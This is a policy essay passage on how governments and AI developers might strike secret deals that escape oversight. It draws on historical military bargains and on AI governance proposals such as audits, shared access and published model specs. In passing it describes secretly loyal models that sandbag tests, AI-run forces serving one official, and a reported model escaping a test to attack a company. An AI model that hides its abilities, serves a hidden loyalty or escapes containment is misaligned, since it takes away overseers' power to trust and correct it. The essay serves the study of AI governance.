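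The developer would want protection. *Locked Down* (Leicht, 2026) argues that the US government and the leading developers already depend on each other. The government needs the companies for its strategic lead and a rising stock market, and the companies accept much government control to stay in the race. Much of this control has no basis in statute. Officials let developers know that they want a say in security decisions, and developers go along for fear of something worse. Leicht expects agencies to discover that they can delay a release by returning a call on Monday instead of Friday. An official with that much discretion could also do a developer a favour by calling back early, which would leave almost no trace.

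*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes a developer and the White House hiding a whole project together. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, estimates that companies typically announce a new ability three to nine months after their models first have it. He predicts that leaders who reached AGI would try to extend this delay because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a forced shutdown. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for judging whether the systems were safe.

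The developer would still have a reason to tell the president. If the White House didn't know about the project and an employee disclosed it, officials might shut it down. A president who already knew, and who believed that secrecy kept the technology from China, would see the employee as a traitor. The White House could also help discredit the employee, and Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could stop the project without the president's approval. As a precedent for hiding a project from Congress, he cites the Manhattan Project, whose leaders feared that Congress would cut off their funding.

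Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, imagines a less formal beginning in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025). Two officials visit each leading developer and ask to follow its progress. They say the visit is "nothing official" and that they hope it stays that way, because otherwise Congress or the president would get involved. They probably also mention the legal consequences of refusing. Herd says he has no expertise in government and offers the visit as one of several possibilities.

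Officials and a developer could also agree on whom a system obeys. In one of Forethought's examples, a country facing a hostile rival buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that they follow the commander-in-chief's orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations. The parties could have left out the priority deliberately, but the contract would look as if they had just been in a hurry.

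*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo co-wrote, has an ending in which a superintelligent system serves a committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee releases the AI to the public and uses its power largely for the good of the world, but everyone else has to rely on the committee's goodwill.

Many of these scenarios would not involve a side agreement. In one Forethought story, the director of a government project secretly makes the army's AI systems loyal to himself and then has robots surround the White House. He deceives the officials above him rather than making an agreement with them. In another story, a popular president openly demands that government AI put presidential directives first, so critics can see the plan and fight it.

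Hiding a project from Congress would count as an exemption from oversight only if the law required someone to report the project or submit it for review. When Forethought wrote, developers had no duty to tell the public what their internal models could do. Because legislators have not yet written such rules, much of what these writers fear could happen without anyone suspending one.

### How a developer's position differs from an army's

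| | Ebert and Groener, 1918 | Other army cases | Officials and an AI developer (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the official needs | Troops to keep order until an election | A handover of power, an end to a mutiny, or weapons without public debate | Early or exclusive use of the best models |
| What the body can threaten | To resign or withhold troops | To seize power or defy the courts | To refuse service or criticise the government in public |
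| Whether a substitute exists | Hardly any | None | Yes, while rivals are close behind |
| How many people know | Two leaders and some of their staff | From a few negotiators to officials in several ministries | A few dozen, if Kokotajlo is right |
| What records remain | A letter and an order from weeks later | None from Uruguay's talks; a protocol in Turkey and a statute in Chile | Contracts, emails and computer logs, unless someone deletes them |
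| Who could expose it | Either leader | Police, reporters, company directors, parliamentary investigators | Staff, investors, rivals, auditors, foreign spies |

The clearest difference is that the governments in the army cases lacked the force to overrule the soldiers. Ebert had hardly any other troops to call on, and Argentina's president faced mutineers whom loyal units would not attack. An AI developer that dislikes an official's terms can refuse to supply the government, but the government can then punish it and turn to a rival, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Leicht suggests reading the US export-control rules and the Defense Production Act to judge how quickly a president could turn a private developer into something close to a government body.

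The developer would probably have more to fear from a hidden deal today than the official would. The official might also be the one who escapes oversight. Ebert's promises protected the army from the soldiers' councils, whereas a developer might help a president avoid Congress by supplying a system that no committee knows about. An investigator who looked only for favours to the company would miss this benefit to the president.

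Developers may not always be so weak. Amodei compares the danger to the East India Company, a business that took on some state powers. But in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he notes that AI companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would have to do to build an autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious. Forethought imagines a company that orders its robots to build an army of drones when the government tries to break it up, but this would require a fully automated industry, which no company has.

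Competition makes a secret bargain harder to keep. In *AI 2027*, the leading developer's rivals are three to nine months behind, so an official who finds the terms too demanding can break the agreement and go to another supplier. The official could lose that option if AI systems take over AI research, since Forethought argues that a lead of a few months could then become an enormous gap in ability. The official could also lose it if the government merged the companies' work into one project. The official would then have only one supplier and the project would have only one employer, much like a minister and an army.

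### Fewer insiders, more logs

Many people could expose a developer's secret today. Staff change jobs, investors want to know what they are paying for, and foreign customers notice when a service changes. Kokotajlo accepts that secrecy might fail if an AGI had to learn from millions of customers. A commenter on his essay thought investors and people in the industry would probably know roughly what was going on anyway. But outsiders could dismiss their claims as hype unless they came from a credible source.

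Automation could reduce the number of people who know about a hidden deal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI did 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products. Engineers who no longer write code may still review it and know what it is for. But Forethought expects AI to eventually replace researchers as well, which might leave only senior leaders with access to the strongest models.

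A smaller group could make a fragile agreement last. Suppose 40 insiders, all equally likely to talk, together create a 20 per cent chance of exposure each year. If software replaces 30 of them, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. In the model of repeated dealings, with r at 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, the agreement fails when the risk is 20 per cent (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48) and holds when it is 5 per cent (0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57).

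The parties would also need fewer people to carry out their agreement, and an automated force built to obey one person would have no commanders who might refuse orders. Ebert and Groener's plan for Berlin collapsed when the soldiers went home. *Liberty by Design* argues that institutions often avoid illegal acts because employees might refuse or tell the public. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) cites a recent example of refusal, by South Korean commanders during the constitutional crisis of 2024.

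However, AI systems can leave far more evidence than a telephone call between two men. Forethought's 2026 article points out that these systems write out their reasoning and automatically create records, which auditors could search with the help of other AI systems. But government contracts often forbid the developer to keep any data, which would leave the only full set of logs with the agency whose conduct was in question.

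Officials may also find it harder to check what a developer gives them than what an army gives them. Ministers have always relied on officers' expertise, but Ebert could see whether the divisions had reached Berlin. Kokotajlo expects a president to lack the knowledge to judge whether a system is safe, and to consult few outside experts because any of them might leak. According to Forethought, a developer's leaders could also hide how capable their systems are, for instance by having a secretly loyal model deliberately do badly on tests. An official could then grant an exemption without knowing what it covered, as Captain Lohmann's superiors did with the German navy's secret fund.

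Some developers might come to want protection from trial, as Uruguay's officers did. Kokotajlo suggests that the leaders of a secret project may hold on to power because they fear that courts would judge their reckless decisions. They could make more such decisions with each month of secrecy, which would give them more reason to keep the agreement going.

### Shared access and published terms

Forethought's main remedy is to keep any small group from having the best systems to itself. It recommends that developers make most abilities public and, where that is too dangerous, give auditors, staff and legislators from all major parties the same access as the head of state. The exceptions are hacking tools, which should go first to the people who defend critical systems, and weapons research, which several government bodies should oversee without spreading it widely.

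Shared access would make an exclusive deal harder to arrange, but it would not help with a model that outsiders have never heard of. Kokotajlo therefore wants companies to publish the best scores of their internal models once these pass a set level. He also wants them to let at least 10,000 outside researchers test, under monitoring, every model still in internal use. Companies would publish their arguments that the systems are safe, and staff could criticise these in public without asking permission. A company that hid a model after making these promises would have to actively deceive the public, and its own staff could point to the broken promise.

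One critic replied to Kokotajlo that openness would not spread power, because whoever sets the system's goals would still have it. On this view, a president who learned of the project could take it over. The reply is persuasive about who makes the final decision, but if the public knew about the project, Congress and the courts could at least try to intervene before anyone had that much power.

Forethought also wants developers to publish their model specs, the documents that set out how a system should behave, with redactions where security requires them. The appendix discusses a problem very close to a side agreement. To stop people from exploiting loopholes, a developer might train a system to follow what the spec's authors meant. If the authors had intentions that nobody else could find in the text, a powerful system would act on them, and the published spec would be genuine but misleading.

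Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to build military hardware in private or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. He considers links between AI companies and the government necessary but wants them limited. He heads an AI company, so he has an interest in promises that it can write for itself.

In 2025 Forethought considered contracts a promising way to share influence, because each side could veto the other's most dangerous projects and the arrangement seemed relatively easy to implement. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic counts against this optimism. A developer might be able to insist on a veto if its rivals did too, but if it insists alone, it can lose the customer.

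### Audits and rules for a government project

Auditors would need more than conversations with the finished model to find a hidden loyalty, because its makers could have trained it to pass tests. Forethought proposes giving auditors access to the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the code behind it and the record of every change.

Amodei proposes mandatory testing of AI models by qualified third parties for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up these dangers. The government could block a model's release only because of these risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. Limiting the grounds for blocking a release would make hidden deals less likely, because an official who can block a model for any reason has more to offer in return for a favour.

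Leicht supports outside evaluators partly because they would weaken the intelligence agencies' claim to be the only ones with the necessary skills. Two such groups, METR and Redwood Research, took on evaluating what went wrong when an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. But evaluators examine models and incidents, and uncovering a spoken promise between an executive and an official requires the power to question both people and demand their records.

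*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes bodies with legal powers for a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. Congress would create a board of civilian technical experts, and the project would need its approval to train a much larger model or to start using a new one internally. Potentially irreversible decisions would need more than a simple majority. One precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Its members need Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations, but the AGI board's decisions would be binding.

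A special inspector general, like the one for reconstruction in Afghanistan, could audit the project. US inspectors general can already subpoena records, and the defence secretary has to send Congress their findings twice a year. An inspector with these powers could have found the CIA's 1954 understanding in the agency's files.

The board would do less to prevent abuse. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside the paper's scope and wants the board to judge technical safety, not strategy, so a private promise about how the president may use a finished system would mostly fall outside the board's responsibilities.

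Forethought's 2026 article proposes rules for that situation. Agencies would have to log their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. Software would report suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee, and the GAO would get more capacity to examine national security uses. The article also recommends drafting a template for a government AI project with outside audits and an expiry date before a crisis, because officials in a hurry tend to use whatever plan already exists.

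### Security, speed and the case for closer state ties

Everyone who gains access to a dangerous system is another target for spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with existing components could have Chinese sabotage tools hidden in its data centres. Forethought accepts that sharing dangerous abilities can help terrorists and foreign adversaries obtain them. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay objected that published scores and wider access would show competitors which research directions work and help them raise money.

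Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy because he feared that openness would speed up a race. He now thinks rivals will race as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will probably learn what is happening whatever the American public knows. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. But Soviet spies might have learned even more from a less secretive project. Security is a good reason to lock up weapon designs and the files that make up a trained model, but a much weaker reason to keep a cleared committee from seeing the terms on which a company gave the president access.

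Safeguards also take time. Forethought conceded in a 2026 article that protecting democracy is useful only if the democracy survives foreign competition, so it prefers rules that hardly slow the government's use of AI. Officials could use the same argument to suspend the rules in an emergency. The 1918 agreement and Argentina's Due Obedience law were both responses to emergencies.

Some writers argue that closer ties to the state would improve oversight. Private developers answer to few public bodies, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) predicts that a private company, perhaps with government partners, will build superintelligence with minimal public oversight. Inspectors general and congressional auditors would oversee a government project. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that such a project could follow one set of rules for pausing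 development without losing ground to a less careful American competitor. Herd says fewer projects would also mean fewer chances of accident or misuse, but he fears that government control could put power in dangerous hands and worsen the race with China.

The army and intelligence cases give reason to doubt that state control is enough. Officials used their authority over the German army and the CIA, both part of the state, to shield them from parliament or prosecutors. It also matters which part of the state gains influence. Leicht warns that once information about AI is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they have the knowledge to handle the next decision. 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026) reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, complained on a podcast that roughly 15 people were improvising American AI governance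 and bypassing civilian standards bodies. Ball now works for OpenAI, which may benefit from looser state control, but a group that small could easily keep an agreement secret.

Forethought recommends avoiding a single national project unless it is needed to reduce other risks. Without competitors, nobody else would have systems good enough to check the project's own, and the project would have less commercial reason to share its systems. Foreign partners might provide some of the missing checks. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* argues that countries sharing a project would probably insist on checks and balances. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists drawbacks including more bureaucracy and weaker security, because more parties would be involved. Even an international project would concentrate power more than regulated private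 companies would.

Forethought acknowledges that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. It argues, however, that one side cannot remove all of them alone, and that many people who might abuse power would do so only if an easy opportunity came up. The 1918 agreement gives some support to the second point, since Ebert does not seem to have sought a private deal with the army before Groener offered him one.
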